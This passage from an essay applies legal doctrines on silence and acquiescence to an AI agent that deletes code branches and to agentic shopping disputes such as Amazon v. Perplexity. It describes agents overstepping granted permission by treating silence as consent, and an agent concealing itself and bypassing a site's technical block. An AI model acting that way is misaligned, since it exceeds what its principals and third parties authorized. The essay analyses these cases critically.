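### When a habit binds a factory

A collective agreement between a union and an employer can't mention everything people do in a factory. When the two sides disagree about an unwritten practice, a labour arbitrator often has to decide whether it has become binding. Richard Mittenthal's 1961 paper, *Past Practice and the Administration of Collective Bargaining Agreements*, set out tests for this. The Montana Department of Labor & Industry's 2024 conference material, *Past Practice*, still treats that paper and Mittenthal's later reassessment as the two sources on the subject.

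A practice has to be clear and consistent, meaning that people in the plant respond to the same situation in the same way. They must also have repeated it over time, though Mittenthal didn't think anyone could give a formula for how long. Employees and supervisors both have to know about it and regard it as the proper way to do things. Long acquiescence can show that they do, while constant complaints suggest that they don't. It may also matter whether the practice is mutual, meaning that it came from a joint understanding and not just from the employer's choice.

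Mittenthal also gave an example of a dispute over how broadly to describe a practice. While a plant was on a forty-hour week, workers in one department had always done a certain kind of extra work at overtime rates. When the week fell to thirty-two hours, the employer shared the extra work with other departments. The union said that under the practice the work belonged to the department, while the employer said the department got it only when it was overtime. Mittenthal would have chosen the employer's narrower description unless the purpose of the practice supported the broader one.

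That is also a sensible way to describe the branch agent's habit. If the purpose was to clear clutter, the habit covers only merged branches, because unmerged work isn't clutter.

The most influential account of mutuality came from Harry Shulman, who decided disputes between Ford and the United Automobile Workers. In 1952 he distinguished practices that both sides had agreed on from methods that management had chosen for convenience or that had simply developed. Neither side could change an agreed practice alone. The other methods were "merely present ways, not prescribed ways, of doing things", and management could change them as freely as it had adopted them. If those methods were binding, Shulman said, the two sides would spend great effort negotiating details while unknowingly committing themselves to more important things.

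Most practices begin without discussion, so arbitrators often infer the agreement from acquiescence. In the later reassessment, *The Ever-Present Past*, Mittenthal (1994) supposed that arbitrators would find an agreement behind a long-standing paid lunch break but not behind an eight o'clock start, and would disagree about an annual Thanksgiving turkey. Such judgments depend more on the arbitrator's view of what employers should be free to change than on what the two sides agreed.

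| Kind of practice | Example | How the employer can end it |
|---|---|---|
| A method management chose | Moving materials on hand trucks | Change the method |
| A breach of the rules that management overlooked | Arriving less than five minutes late | Tell employees that it will no longer overlook it |
| A binding benefit that the agreement doesn't mention | A paid lunch break | Reject it when negotiating the next agreement |
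| A settled reading of unclear wording | Whether a "day" for overtime starts at midnight or with the shift | Get the wording changed, or the union's consent |

Many arbitrators treated silence in negotiations as agreement that existing practices would continue. Shulman doubted that employers and unions generally had this understanding. Alex Elson, who replied to Mittenthal's 1961 paper, pointed out that union officials might not know about a practice in one department, or might know and keep quiet because raising it could force them to concede something elsewhere. Another respondent, John Hogan, thought that failing to enforce a clear contract right normally leaves the right intact, since companies may hold back to keep good relations and unions may want to avoid the cost of arbitration.

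Mittenthal later admitted overlooking the question of whose knowledge counts. In a plant of 50 workers, the people who administer the agreement probably know what goes on. In a plant of 5,000, a department can have a habit that those people have never heard of, and such a habit can't bind the whole plant. By the same reasoning, if only the release lead knows about the deletions, the lead's tolerance doesn't show whether the other teams that use the repository accept them.

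Past practice had also become less important by 1994. Arbitrators usually followed clear contract wording even when it conflicted with a practice both sides had accepted, and some employers had negotiated clauses that abolished every practice not written into the agreement.

The branch deletions look like what Shulman called present ways of doing things. Nobody explicitly agreed to them and they don't clarify any unclear instruction, so the lead could end them at any time.

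### A lift in Bournemouth

Estoppel can prevent someone from going back to their strict rights even after fair notice, because the other side has acted on the belief that they wouldn't. Mr Justice Fry, whose account of acquiescence courts still quote in disputes over land, set a demanding test for this in *Willmott v Barber* in 1880:

1. The person asking for protection was mistaken about their legal rights.
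2. They spent money, or did something else, because of that mistake.
3. The owner knew about their own right and knew that it conflicted with the one claimed.
4. The owner knew about the other person's mistake.
5. The owner encouraged them, either actively or by not asserting the right.

Under this test, an owner who sees a neighbour building on the wrong side of the boundary, realizes the mistake and says nothing may lose the right to object. The owner keeps that right if they were making the same mistake about the boundary.

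Mr Justice Oliver relaxed the test in a case about three shops in Bournemouth, usually cited from its 1982 law report. According to the Estates Gazette's *Taylor Fashions Ltd v Liverpool Victoria Friendly Society*, Taylors leased one shop until 1976, with an option to renew for fourteen years if it installed a lift. It did so at considerable expense, with the landlord's knowledge. Another company, Olds, leased the shop next door and later the third, on terms that depended on Taylors' option. In 1960 a court decided in an unrelated case that such options didn't bind someone who bought the building unless they were on a public register. Taylors' option wasn't registered, but the landlord, which had bought the building, realized this only in 1975. It then refused to honour the option.

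The landlord had a good defence under Fry's test, because it hadn't known that the option was void when the tenants spent their money. Oliver decided that an owner must know what the other person believes but needn't know that the belief is wrong. He asked instead whether it would be unconscionable for the landlord to take advantage of a shared mistake. That question is vaguer than Fry's, but it has lasted. In *Equity and conscience*, Etherton (2017) still listed estoppel over property among the areas of law that require unconscionable conduct.

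Taylors lost even on the easier test. The lease allowed the lift, so the landlord couldn't lawfully have objected to it, and its silence didn't count as encouragement. Taylors also couldn't show that it would have left the lift out if it had known the truth. Olds won because the landlord had presented the option as valid in two documents and had encouraged Olds to spend a large sum and take on the third shop, which Olds wouldn't otherwise have taken.

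Spending money therefore counts only if the other side's conduct helped cause it. The developer who scrapped a clean-up script would be in Taylors' position if the script was broken and due for deletion anyway.

### Writing down that silence changes nothing

Businesses often try to keep tolerated conduct from changing what a contract allows. A no-waiver clause states that a party doesn't give up a term by failing to enforce it on one occasion. A no-oral-modification clause requires changes to the contract to be in writing, and usually signed.

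Courts long doubted that such clauses could work. In 1919 the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo argued that people who can make a contract can also undo any part of it, including the part that forbids informal changes, so even a ban on oral waiver "may itself be waived".

English law has taken the opposite view since the UK Supreme Court decided *Rock Advertising Limited v MWB Business Exchange Centres Limited* (2018). Rock rented London office space from MWB and came to owe more than £12,000. Their contract required all variations to be in writing and signed for both parties. Rock's director phoned MWB's credit controller, and the trial judge found that the controller agreed to let Rock pay later. The controller's boss rejected the plan, and MWB locked Rock out. The Court of Appeal thought that by agreeing to the new schedule, the companies had also agreed to drop the writing requirement.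 The Supreme Court held that they had not, so Rock lost.

Lord Sumption, for the majority, said the parties had agreed that oral changes would have no effect, not that they would never make them. The clause was therefore meant for exactly this kind of telephone call. People who ignore such a clause have most likely forgotten it, which doesn't show that they meant to drop it. The clause also prevents arguments about what somebody said on the telephone and helps a company control which employees can change its contracts, which was roughly the problem at MWB.

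The risk is that someone acts on an informal change and then finds that it doesn't count. Under the Vienna Convention on international sales, which 89 states had ratified by the time of the judgment, a party can lose the protection of a writing clause to the extent that the other side has relied on that party's conduct. English law can protect the relying party through estoppel, but Lord Sumption kept it narrow. It requires at least words or conduct that clearly represent the change as valid despite its informality, and something more than the informal promise itself. Rock had done too little in reliance on the call to establish estoppel.

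Lord Briggs agreed with the result but not with all the reasoning. He thought the parties could still drop the clause orally, either expressly or where the circumstances made it strictly necessary to infer that they had. An example might be a change that the parties must carry out before anyone can sign anything. He thought the two approaches would rarely lead to different results.

Under New York's version of section 2-209, a contract for goods can require a signed writing for any change, and since June 2026 it can also allow another kind of signed record. An attempted change that doesn't meet this requirement can still count as a waiver, which the waiving party can then withdraw in the usual way. So accepting late payments for a year might excuse the lateness for now without changing the contract's due date.

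A software team could use the same device by writing in the agent's instructions that an unanswered log isn't approval, and that only an edit to those instructions changes what the agent may delete. Forty unanswered logs would then change nothing. A passing remark from the lead, such as "just delete the old ones every time, don't bother with the file," is harder to judge. Lord Briggs's approach would probably honor the remark, because the lead has expressly set the requirement aside. Lord Sumption's would not, unless someone had relied on the remark and could point to something beyond the remark itself. Lord Briggs's approach seems the better fit for rules that a lead has written alone and can rewrite at will. But if the requirement also protects colleagues' work, the lead may not be entitled to drop it in conversation, and requiring an edit is a small burden because it takes less than a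 minute.

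## Can governments gain powers because nobody objected?

Officials sometimes act on powers that nobody clearly gave them, and their successors then cite those acts as proof that the power exists. The branch-deleting agent is in a similar position at the forty-first release, because its best evidence of permission is its own record. American presidents have made this kind of argument in court for more than a century, and states use it against one another. Judges have often accepted it, though they usually had other evidence besides the lack of objection.

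### Oil land in Wyoming

In 1897 Congress let anyone explore public oil land and buy it for a nominal sum. By September 1909 people were claiming land in California so fast that the head of the Geological Survey expected the government to have none left there within months, and then to have to buy back oil it had "practically given away". President Taft withdrew public land across an area of about three million acres in California and Wyoming to give Congress time to pass a new law. No statute authorized this. Six months later, William Henshaw and others drilled on a withdrawn plot in Wyoming, found oil and transferred their claim to the Midwest Oil Company and others. The government sued to recover the land.

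The government won in *United States v. Midwest Oil Co* (1915). Justice Lamar, writing for the US Supreme Court, counted at least 252 earlier orders, issued over about eighty years, that had set aside public land without statutory authority. Ninety-nine were for Indian reservations, 109 for military purposes and 44 for bird reserves, and Congress had never repudiated any of them. Lamar accepted that presidents can't create a power just by using it, but he held that courts can presume Congress has consented to a long practice if it knows about the practice and goes along with it. The Court didn't decide whether Taft could have withdrawn the oil land if no earlier president had set aside land this way.

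Lamar borrowed this reasoning from the law of agency, citing the case about Bostwick's letters. He treated Congress as the principal and the president as the agent in charge of its land. His best evidence was from 1902, when the Senate asked which lands officials had withdrawn and on what authority. The Land Office listed about a hundred orders and claimed a long-recognized power to make them. Congress never challenged the answer, and Lamar took its silence as consent for the withdrawals to continue until Congress revoked the power. The branch agent would have similar evidence if its lead had asked what it had been deleting and who had said it could, read the answer, and let it continue.

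The oil company also disputed how to describe the practice. It said earlier presidents had reserved land for a definite public use, such as a fort, while Taft had suspended a law in the hope that Congress would replace it. Lamar replied that a power to reserve land permanently must include a power to withdraw it temporarily. That isn't obviously right, because an AI agent allowed to permanently delete merged code branches isn't necessarily allowed to lock a colleague out of an unmerged one for a day. Lamar's better reply was that since 1850 officials had been withdrawing land to await new legislation.

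Lamar also thought consent was easier to infer because the orders hadn't taken away anyone's existing rights. The branch agent can't make the same argument about a colleague's unmerged work.

### Three seizures and thousands of appointments

In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman ordered the seizure of most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. He told Congress the next morning and again twelve days later, and Congress did nothing. The Supreme Court ruled against him in June.

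Justice Felix Frankfurter agreed with the result in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In his concurring opinion, he accepted that practice can become a "gloss" on the president's constitutional powers, but only if it was "systematic, unbroken", long pursued with Congress's knowledge, and never before questioned. President Roosevelt had seized businesses twelve times before the middle of 1943. Frankfurter set aside three seizures that rested on statutes and six that came after Congress had declared war. The remaining three took place between June and December 1941, and he thought them far too few to compare with the land orders.

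The same distinction applies to the branch agent's record. If the lead had asked for a clean-up before ten of the forty releases, those ten deletions would not be evidence of what the agent may do without being asked.

Presidents had a much longer record in *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014). The Constitution normally requires the Senate's consent to senior appointments but lets the president fill vacancies alone during "the Recess of the Senate". In January 2012 President Obama used this power to appoint three members of the National Labor Relations Board, which decides disputes between employers and unions. The Senate was then holding brief sessions every Tuesday and Friday but planned to do no business at them. A Pepsi-Cola distributor that had lost a case before the board challenged the appointments.

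Five justices agreed with Obama that a "recess" can be a break within a session as well as between sessions. Presidents had made appointments during mid-session breaks since 1867, thousands of them if military posts count, and the Senate as a body had done nothing to deny their validity for at least three-quarters of a century. But Obama still lost, because the brief sessions had left a break of only three days. The justices used the same history to limit the power. They couldn't find a single appointment during a mid-session break of less than ten days, so they presumed that anything shorter was too short.

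Justice Scalia and three others agreed that the appointments were invalid but objected to relying on practice. SCOTUSblog reported that Scalia had pressed the government at oral argument on whether the text should prevail when practice contradicts it. In his opinion, he accused the majority of an "adverse-possession theory of executive authority". The comparison is a little unfair, since the majority believed the Senate had gone along with the practice, and a squatter can gain title to land without the owner's agreement. But once a court has recognized a power, taking it back can be almost as hard as recovering land lost to a squatter.

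### Why a legislature stays silent

In *Historical Gloss and the Separation of Powers* (2012), Curtis Bradley and Trevor Morrison argued that lawyers infer too much from Congress's silence. Treating silence as agreement assumes that each branch will defend its powers against the others, as James Madison expected. But members of Congress often feel more loyalty to their party than to Congress, and they gain little personally from protecting its powers. Even if most of them object, a presidential veto may stop them from passing a law.

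Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both houses. If all 100 senators vote, 34 can block an override, so 66 could oppose a practice without Congress enacting an objection. In early 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, with 59 senators in favour. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House failed to override the veto. Anyone who looked only at enacted laws would think Congress had acquiesced.

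*Midwest Oil* has the same weakness. Lamar thought the land orders could do no harm because Congress was free to disown them, but Congress might have needed the president's signature to do so. *Congress and the Challenges of Historical Gloss* (2025) discusses one proposed remedy, in which courts would count opposition from majorities in both houses even if a veto stopped it from becoming law. Courts would then read the president's claimed authority narrowly if it was ambiguous.

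Congress may well notice a practice, but it is unlikely to object formally even if most members disapprove. Bradley and Morrison therefore want courts to be more cautious about legislative silence, though not to ignore it. They give more weight to a president's silence about what Congress does, and to practices that both parties have followed in office.

Bradley also helped to supply the defence of relying on practice. In *Doing Gloss*, he gave four reasons for it:

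- Courts should respect a view of the Constitution that the other branches share.
- Judges may have little else to guide them when the text is vague.
- A practice that has lasted probably works reasonably well, and ending it could have unforeseen effects.
- People have arranged their affairs around it.

Only the first depends on real agreement between the branches. The others can apply even if Congress stayed silent because it was divided or inattentive. One can therefore accept everything Bradley and Morrison say about Congress and still think a court should leave an old practice alone. Bradley's 2024 book on foreign affairs goes further. Chachko (2025) writes in *History and the Separation of Powers* that the book shows sustained practice has redefined the powers of both branches.

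This is a good reason not to disrupt a government, but a much weaker reason to let an agent repeat an action. A court that overturned a century of appointments could have thrown many official decisions into doubt. By contrast, if the branch agent stops deleting branches until the lead answers a question, the repository gets a bit messier.

*Doing Gloss* also explains that silence from Congress is more informative when a party other than the president's controls it, and when Congress is already dealing with the subject. The justices in *Noel Canning* conceded that the Senate "cannot easily register opposition as a body", but it had objected to related practices. In 1905 a Senate committee protested after President Theodore Roosevelt made over 160 appointments in the instant between two sessions. Congress had also refused for decades to pay some recess appointees. Its failure to complain about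 mid-session appointments was therefore more informative. Similarly, a lead's silence about deleted branches is more informative if the lead corrects a typo just below the list of them.

### A power nobody had used

A long record of not using a power can count against an agent that later claims it. Between February and April 2025, President Trump imposed tariffs on imports from almost every country under a 1977 law that lets presidents "regulate" importation during an emergency. The Supreme Court ruled against him six to three in *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). The majority relied mainly on the law's wording, because it never mentions tariffs and Congress had always been explicit when it delegated the power to impose them. All six justices also noted that no earlier president had found such a power in the law, and called this "strong evidence" that it didn't exist.

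Presidents had regularly used the same law for other things, such as blocking diamonds from rebels in Sierra Leone. Those uses didn't help Trump, because raising revenue is a different kind of act. President Nixon's 1971 import surcharge didn't help either, because it lasted less than five months and Nixon's government cited an earlier version of the law only after someone sued.

The fact that a power has never been used is weaker evidence that it doesn't exist if nobody has had a reason to use it. A release agent that has never restored a corrupted branch may never have encountered one. By contrast, Trump's predecessors, and Trump himself in his first term, wanted tariffs on products from tyres to washing machines, but they used other laws to impose them.

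Justice Gorsuch, who agreed with the majority, returned to agency law, citing an 1841 case in which a mine's manager couldn't borrow money on the owner's credit without express authority, even in an emergency. He also noted that an ordinary principal can simply withdraw an agent's authority, while Congress usually has to overcome a veto by the president who wants to keep the power. He saw this difference as a reason to demand clear authority at the start.

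An ordinary principal, such as a lead, can stop the branch agent with one message. But suppose twelve developers own the repository jointly and can change the agent's instructions only by a two-thirds vote. Seven of them could dislike the deletions and still fail to stop them. The agent could infer more from the developers' silence if any one of them could veto the deletions, as long as they all knew about them.

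### Trawlers and a temple

States have no common legislature, and some of the law between them comes from their own conduct. A general practice becomes customary international law if states accept it as legally required or permitted. A state's silence can help create such a rule and can also cause that state to lose a particular right.

In 1935 Norway drew straight lines between points on its outer islands and headlands and measured its exclusive fishing zone from those lines instead of from the shore. This shut British trawlers out of large areas of sea. Britain sued, and in 1951 the International Court of Justice ruled for Norway in the Anglo-Norwegian Fisheries case. The judges thought the lines suited Norway's broken coast. They added that Norway could have enforced its system against Britain anyway, because Britain had not contested it for more than sixty years. Norway had used similar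 lines in an 1869 decree, and Britain made no formal protest until 1933.

Britain said it hadn't known that Norway had such a system. The judges didn't believe that a naval power with large fishing interests in the North Sea could have missed it, especially as France had asked Norway about the 1869 decree at the time. This seems rather hard on Britain, because the decree covered only one stretch of coast and British trawlers didn't start fishing off northern Norway until about 1906. Britain had little reason to complain before then.

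Siam, now Thailand, had a more obvious reason to object. In 1904 it agreed with France, which then ruled Cambodia, that their border in the Dangrek mountains would follow the watershed. French officers drew the maps, and one map showed the temple of Preah Vihear on the Cambodian side, although Thailand later argued that the true watershed left the temple in Thailand. Siam received the maps in 1908. Its interior minister, Prince Damrong, thanked the French and asked for fifteen more copies. In 1930 he visited the temple, where a French official received him under the French flag, and Siam still didn't protest.

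The International Court of Justice awarded the temple to Cambodia in 1962 by nine votes to three. The majority held that Siam should have reacted to the maps within a reasonable time if it disagreed with them. It also noted that Thailand had enjoyed a stable frontier for fifty years, an argument close to estoppel. But the prince's daughter, who had gone with him in 1930, said the Siamese had kept quiet because a protest would only have given France an excuse to seize more land. Simmons would not count silence as consent if objecting were that dangerous. The daughter's explanation is less convincing for Siam's request for extra copies, which nobody had forced it to make.

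The International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, restated the rule on silence in 2018. A failure to react over time can be evidence that states accept a practice as law, if they "were in a position to react" and the circumstances called for a reaction. According to its commentary, a state must have known about the practice, or the circumstances must show that it should have, and it must have had enough time and ability to respond. These conditions matter most for small states, which can't monitor everything that larger ones do. They also suit the case of a developer who receives two hundred automated messages a day and could miss the one that lists the deleted branches.

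### Objecting in advance

The Fisheries judges also considered a supposed rule that a line across the mouth of a bay could be no more than ten miles long. They doubted that it was a general rule, and said that even if it was, it couldn't bind Norway, because Norway had always opposed applying it to the Norwegian coast.

Lawyers now call a state in Norway's position a persistent objector. Under the Commission's 2018 conclusions, a state that objects while a customary rule is still forming isn't bound by it for as long as it maintains the objection. Objecting after the rule has formed is too late. The state has to object clearly and make the objection known to other states. It needn't protest every time someone follows the rule, but should repeat the objection when silence might suggest that it has given in, for instance at a conference that reaffirms the rule. The Commission left open whether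 a state can exempt itself this way from the most fundamental rules, such as the ban on genocide.

American presidents did something similar with the legislative veto, which let Congress, or even one house, cancel an executive decision without passing a law. From 1932 onwards, Congress put 295 such provisions into 196 statutes, most of which presidents signed. The Supreme Court nevertheless struck down the device in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983. The Court based its decision on the Constitution's procedure for making laws, but it also noted that eleven presidents had gone on record against legislative vetoes. Signing a bill that contained one was therefore poor evidence that a president accepted the device.

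Suppose that after the third release a colleague had told the team, "Please don't let the agent delete my branches." The colleague wouldn't need to repeat this after each of the next thirty-seven releases, and the agent couldn't treat the later silence as a change of mind. A reminder might be sensible if the team later wrote a general policy on stale branches. Like Norway's objection, though, the colleague's would protect only the colleague, and the team could keep accepting the deletion of everyone else's branches.

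A developer who joined after the thirtieth release would have had no chance to object early. Many former colonies objected on the same grounds to customary rules that formed before their independence. International law generally binds new states to those rules anyway, but a team lead can add the new developer's branches to the exceptions on the day the developer asks.

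## Does an outsider's silence authorize an AI agent?

AI agents often use things that belong to people they don't work for. To buy shoes for someone, an agent loads a shop's web pages and may log in to the customer's account. The shop isn't the agent's principal and may never have mentioned agents. Hardly anyone could use the web, or knock on a stranger's door, if they first needed the owner's express permission, so courts infer permission from custom. That permission covers only some acts, and owners can usually withdraw it.

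### Mussels and a police dog

In 1922 the US Supreme Court decided McKee v. Gratz, a dispute over mussels that came from private land in Missouri. Under the old English rule, anyone who set foot on another person's land without permission was trespassing. Justice Holmes thought Americans had relaxed this rule for the country's large stretches of unfenced, uncultivated land. People customarily walked, hunted and fished there until the owner told them to stop, and a court could infer a licence from that custom. (A licence is permission to do something that would otherwise be a trespass.)

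This licence differs from both prescription and a team lead's acquiescence. It covers the first hunter to cross the land as much as the fiftieth. It comes from what owners generally tolerate, so nobody has to show that this particular owner knew about the hunters. No hunter gains a lasting right, and the owner can end the licence by putting up a sign.

Custom also limits what a visitor may do. In 2006 police in Miami took a drug-sniffing dog onto Joelis Jardines's porch without a warrant, and the dog smelled marijuana at the front door. In Florida v. Jardines (2013), the Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this was a search under the Constitution. Justice Scalia wrote that custom lets a visitor walk up the front path, knock, wait briefly and then leave unless invited to stay. It doesn't cover coming to the door to look for evidence with a police dog.

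Justice Alito, writing for the four dissenters, thought the officers' purpose shouldn't matter. Police may lawfully knock on a door in the hope that a conversation will produce evidence, and people have walked up to front doors with dogs for centuries. A homeowner can't see a visitor's purpose, but Scalia relied on what the officers visibly did, and a homeowner can easily tell a trained dog sniffing along the bottom of a door from a neighbour's pet.

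Suppose the branch-deleting agent also visits a supplier's public download page after each release, to check for a new version of software the team uses. Custom allowed the first visit, so forty visits without a complaint give the agent no further permission. If the agent copied the supplier's entire archive after the forty-first release, the earlier visits wouldn't excuse it, because copying an archive serves a different purpose from looking up a version number. What custom allows is less clear when agents do things that only people used to do, such as shopping from inside a customer's account, because there has hardly been time for a custom to form.

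### Gates up and gates down

The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law from 1986, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer "without authorization" and lets some victims sue. Congress didn't define that phrase, so judges have had to decide whether it covers people who use a website after its owner has told them to stop.

In Van Buren v. United States (2021), a Georgia police sergeant had taken money to look up a licence plate in a police database that he was entitled to use only for police work. The Supreme Court held that he hadn't broken the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, because he was allowed to access the database and his bad motive didn't change that. Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, a commentary in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology's online Digest, quotes the Court's test that a person "either can or cannot access a computer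 system".

Purpose therefore matters much less under this Act than it did for the porch visit in Jardines. One reason is that people can go to prison for violating the Act, and the Court didn't want to criminalize "a breathtaking amount of commonplace computer activity". The Court left open whether only technical barriers, such as passwords, count as gates, or whether contracts and policies can too.

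The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, has decided two cases in which a website told a company to stop accessing it. In one, hiQ collected public LinkedIn profiles and used them to predict which employees might leave their jobs. LinkedIn demanded by letter in 2017 that hiQ stop. In 2022 the judges thought the Act probably didn't apply, because anyone could see the profiles without logging in, so LinkedIn had no permission to revoke. LinkedIn still won, because a lower court found later that year that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ settled.

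The other case, Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), involved accounts with passwords. Power ran a website that combined people's social network accounts, and in 2008 it got users' permission to send invitations to their Facebook friends. Facebook sent Power a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet address, but Power switched to other addresses. The judges accepted that Power might at first have reasonably thought the users' permission was enough, but held that after the letter it also needed permission from Facebook, which stored the data on its own servers. They compared Power to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box, enters the bank carrying a shotgun, and is thrown out, after which the friend's permission isn't enough to let them back in.

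On this reasoning, Facebook's silence allowed Power to rely on what the users had agreed to, but only until Facebook objected.

### Amazon v. Perplexity

The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, with an optional agent called the Assistant that can shop on Amazon through a customer's account. ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) explains that the browser runs on the customer's computer. The Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site.

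Amazon objected to this repeatedly. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* summarizes the complaint, in which Amazon says it told Perplexity that the agent wasn't permitted in Amazon's store. On 19 August 2025 Amazon added a technical barrier, and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version of Comet that bypassed it. Amazon complained to Perplexity's chief executive twice in September. In a formal letter on 31 October, Amazon (2025) added that Comet might not choose the best price or delivery method for Amazon's customers. It sued in November under the federal Act and a similar California law.

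Much of the dispute between Amazon and Perplexity is about disclosure. Browsers normally send websites a user-agent string, a short piece of text that identifies the software, and Perplexity chose not to send one showing that an agent was active. In its complaint, quoted on the blog Educated Guesswork, Amazon asserts a right to "know and control who is accessing its private servers". Amazon may be claiming too much, but if an agent looks exactly like a customer, the site's silence about it can't be a sign of agreement. Secret use doesn't count towards prescription for the same reason.

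In March 2026 a federal judge in California ordered Perplexity to keep its agent out of Amazon's password-protected accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026) explains that the customers had permitted the access but Amazon had prohibited it. The judge relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*. The Ninth Circuit put the order on hold before it took effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026).

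On 4 August the Ninth Circuit set the order aside, finding that Amazon was unlikely to win under either law. The federal Act applies to "whoever" accesses a computer, and the judges called the Assistant "a tool, not a person". Because the customer's browser communicated with Amazon, the customer, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. The digital-rights group EFF had urged the judges to take this view. The judges also worried that Amazon's interpretation could expose ordinary customers to prosecution for helping their agents.

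The judges did not decide whether Perplexity could ignore Amazon's refusal, because that question arises only if Perplexity accessed Amazon's computers. They also didn't overrule Power Ventures. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes them as writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI." They left open whether a company with more control over its agent might itself be accessing a website. A footnote adds that Amazon can still regulate customers' access through its terms of service.

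On 18 August, Amazon asked the full court to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported that the court turned down Amazon's latest attempt to block Perplexity on 10 September, and the case went on in the lower court. *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) describes the amended complaint of 21 September, in which Amazon relies more on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the Ninth Circuit something that Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove that accusation, the August ruling may not protect Perplexity for long, since it was limited to the facts then before the judges.

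That same weekend, Amazon also blocked Meta's agent, Muse. Amazon had first asked Meta to remove it from the assistant, but Meta declined, according to Bishop (2026) in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*. Customers who sent Muse to the store now saw a message that an unauthorized agent was breaking terms they had agreed to. Customers who continue after seeing this message can hardly say that Amazon's view is unclear.

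### Can a user lend an agent their access?

The August ruling depended partly on Comet running on the customer's computer. Many agents run on the AI company's machines instead, and the same purchase might then count as access by the company. Wu thinks that where the software runs shouldn't decide the matter. Wu proposes that courts presume that a company whose agent follows a user's directions inherits that user's authorization. A website could defeat the presumption by showing that the company had used the session for its own purposes, such as collecting data for another product.

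Wu first argues from agency law that a website that gives someone an account also gives rights to that person's agents, within the usual limits of an agent's authority. Wu also relies on Van Buren to argue that a customer whose password still works has access, and that a site doesn't withdraw that access by objecting only to the customer's software. Wu therefore doesn't hold Perplexity's evasion of Amazon's barrier against the company. Finally, people need to know in advance what a criminal law forbids, and Wu says they can't if the answer depends on which machine the software runs on or whether the site has objected.

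The last reason is weak for Perplexity, because Amazon had objected in writing. It is much stronger for an ordinary customer, who may not know what the two companies have said to each other.

The agency argument also has a gap, because agency law determines when an agent's acts count as the customer's but doesn't oblige anyone else to deal with that agent. If a customer sends a friend to collect an order, the shop can still turn the friend away because he started a fight there last week. Desai and Riedl doubt that applying agency law directly is the best way to understand AI agents. Wu answers that websites have other remedies. Amazon could close the accounts of customers who use the Assistant, for example, and nothing in the record suggests that it has. That is a fair point about which law Amazon should use, but it doesn't show that Amazon has given permission.

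Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's post, asked why the law shouldn't support a preference that Amazon had expressed so clearly. Websites need some power to keep hostile visitors out. But Goldman also expects them to claim more than they need, and he doesn't want people to have to research whether they're allowed to visit each service they use.

Wu's exception may also miss agents that go wrong while trying to help. Suppose a customer asks for the cheapest printer ink, and the agent cancels a subscription on the account because new subscribers get a discount. Wu's agency reasoning would put the cancellation outside the inherited permission, but the exception covers only companies that pursue their own ends, and the AI company gained nothing here. Courts could ask what the customer requested, but the website never sees the request. Wu suggests using the website's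 server records and evidence that the companies must hand over in a lawsuit, which would be slow and expensive.

The presumption seems reasonable where a website's operator has said nothing about agents. People already use password managers and accessibility tools without asking each site, and an operator who objects to a tool can say so. Once the operator has clearly refused, the presumption would let the user's permission override that refusal, which the judges rejected in Power Ventures. An agent's permission settings can't supply the operator's permission either, because they record only what the agent's user or developer allows.

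### A missing tag

Some rules treat an outsider's silence as permission. Blake Field, a Nevada lawyer, published 51 of his works on his website. Google's software copied the pages, as it did with most of the web, and people could open the stored copies from its search results. A website owner could prevent this by adding a "no-archive" tag to a page. Field knew about the tag but left it out because he hoped to sue, then claimed $2.55 million from Google.

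Blake Field lost Field v. Google, his copyright suit over cached copies of his web pages, in 2006. The federal court in Nevada inferred a licence from his silence because he knew how Google would use his pages and how to stop it. It also found estoppel, since Google had relied on the absence of a "no-archive" tag on those pages. The case is unusually easy because Field knew about the tag. Someone who had never heard of it would have had no real chance to object.

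European Union lawmakers went further in a 2019 copyright directive, which requires member states to let anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (using software to analyse large amounts of material). Owners can opt out by expressly reserving their rights, and for online works they must do so in an appropriate way, such as with a machine-readable notice. If they say nothing, the copying is lawful even if they have never heard of the directive. Research organizations can mine works for scientific purposes even when the owner objects.

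This rule doesn't require anyone's consent. Lawmakers decided that mining was useful enough to make owners who object say so. Lawyers disagree about whether an ordinary sentence in a website's terms counts as machine-readable. That doubt made more sense when software could only look for tags. If an agent reads English well enough to shop, it would be odd for it to ignore a sentence saying "no data mining".

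### A box that was already ticked

EU data protection law takes the opposite approach and doesn't treat silence or inactivity as consent. The General Data Protection Regulation requires a freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous indication of what someone wants, made through a statement or a clear affirmative act. People can also withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it.

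The EU's Court of Justice applied this approach to a prize draw that the German company Planet49 ran online in 2013. The entry form included a box agreeing to cookies, small files that let advertisers follow what people do on the web. The box was already ticked, so anyone who objected had to untick it. In 2019 the judges ruled that leaving the tick in place wasn't valid consent, because a user might not have read the text beside the box, or even noticed the box. Likewise, the team lead might not have read the release log, or even noticed it.

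A company can use personal data without consent if it has another legal basis. For example, it can use a customer's address to deliver an order because the contract requires it. It can also sometimes rely on its own legitimate interests, and people then have a right to object. So even in this field, a company can sometimes use the data of someone who has said nothing, but it can't treat their silence as consent.

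### Who should have to speak?

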